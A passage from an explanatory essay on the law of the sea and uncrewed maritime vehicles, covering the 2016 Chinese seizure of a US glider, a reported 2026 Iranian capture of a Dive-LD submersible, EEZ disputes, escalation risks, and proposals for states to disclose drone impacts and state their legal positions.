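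The case shows much less about a coastal state's powers, because China was not the coastal state. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, place the incident in the Philippines' EEZ, so the United States owed due regard to the Philippines under Article 58(3). The political scientist Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, regards the seizure as purely political, not as an attempt to enforce a view of maritime law in waters that China claims.

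American officials also described the mission inconsistently. In *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident*, Cook (2016) said that such gliders gather "military oceanographic data", including salinity, temperature and the speed of sound. According to The Diplomat's *US China Underwater Drone Incident Legal Grey Areas* (2017), a navy spokesman called the same material "unclassified scientific data". On the permissive reading, the choice between "military" and "scientific" could determine whether the United States needed the Philippines' consent. A government that wants to rely on the military label therefore needs its spokesmen, as well as its engineers, to use it consistently.

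In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had trapped a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre autonomous submersible made by the American company Anduril, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. According to Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, the Pentagon replied that an underwater drone surveying regional waters had "malfunctioned more than a day ago". The Pentagon said it was an older model that had collected no sensitive data, but did not address Iran's account of the capture. O'Connor adds that the Guards also claimed a second vehicle, a Remus 600.

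The Pentagon treated the loss as minor, which fits McKenzie's prediction about political stakes. A Dive-LD costs about $2.5 million, which is expensive for a sensor but far less than the price of a submarine. Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, notes that its makers designed it to be risked in contested waters. But the United States and Iran were already fighting, and the United States had launched new strikes on Iran around the strait about a week earlier, so its restraint over one broken submersible is weak evidence of how it would react in peacetime.

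Hostilities also change the law. Schmitt and Goddard (2017) explain in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* that a belligerent may generally attack an enemy's unmanned system if it is a military objective, and may capture an enemy vessel outside neutral waters. Immunity from a coastal state's police powers does not protect against a wartime enemy.

It is also unclear whether the vehicle was in an EEZ. The territorial seas of Iran and Oman meet in the narrowest part of the strait, and "the entrance" is too vague to settle the question. If the vehicle was in Iran's territorial sea, McKenzie's argument about the EEZ would not apply even in peacetime. The capture is better evidence of why engineering matters. Once a vehicle has broken down, neither an operator nor its software can steer it to safety, so the state can show regard only through its preparations for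 failure.

### More incidents at lower stakes

The ocean may not be safer even if less is at stake in each incident. In the 2024 article on Australia's plans for six "optionally crewed" warships, McKenzie warned that uncrewed vessels may lead states to take more risks. If a navy sends ten times as many vehicles because it is willing to lose them, there will be more chances for disputes.

Baker warns that opponents may respect a crewless craft less than a warship, which makes it easier to detain or destroy, and that a government could even use one as bait. States may tolerate surveillance by itself as statecraft, but in the EEZ, the coastal state's limited powers and disagreement over acceptable conduct could lead governments to misjudge each other. A series of small incidents might then provoke a response that no single incident would have.

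Baker leaves open whether UMVs will make escalation more or less likely overall. Her paper synthesises other people's research for military strategists, and she states that she is not a lawyer. Her account of escalation is best taken as a hypothesis, and the quick settlement of the 2016 dispute neither confirms nor refutes it.

### McKenzie's proposals to states

McKenzie suggests that deploying states share their assessments of a UMV's environmental and economic impact. This could close some of the gaps, and a navy could do it for a type of vehicle without revealing any mission. It might publish how often its gliders foul nets, how loud their sonar is and what happens to the batteries when one sinks. Coastal states would then have some basis for judging claims that the risk is minimal, which they now mostly have to take on trust.

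McKenzie also proposes that the deploying state confirm that the data it collected had only military use. This would address the purpose test directly, but it is the hardest of the proposals to verify because a coastal state cannot inspect a foreign navy's archive. The assurance would still have some value, because a navy that later released the readings for research would publicly contradict itself.

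The last proposal, from McKenzie, is for governments such as Australia's to state publicly what they believe uncrewed vessels may do. Such statements contribute to customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they accept as law. McKenzie thinks an amendment to UNCLOS is unlikely because so many states would have to agree. New civilian rules will not settle the question for navies either. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, is drafting a code for autonomous surface ships, but Baker expects it to concentrate on safety, pollution and liability, and to enter into force only in 2032.

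A public position also constrains the government that takes it. If Australia declares that its gliders may listen in a neighbour's EEZ without notice, it will have trouble objecting when a foreign glider does the same in Australia's. Coastal states that hold the restrictive view have a reason to state it publicly too, since other governments may later treat their silence as acceptance.
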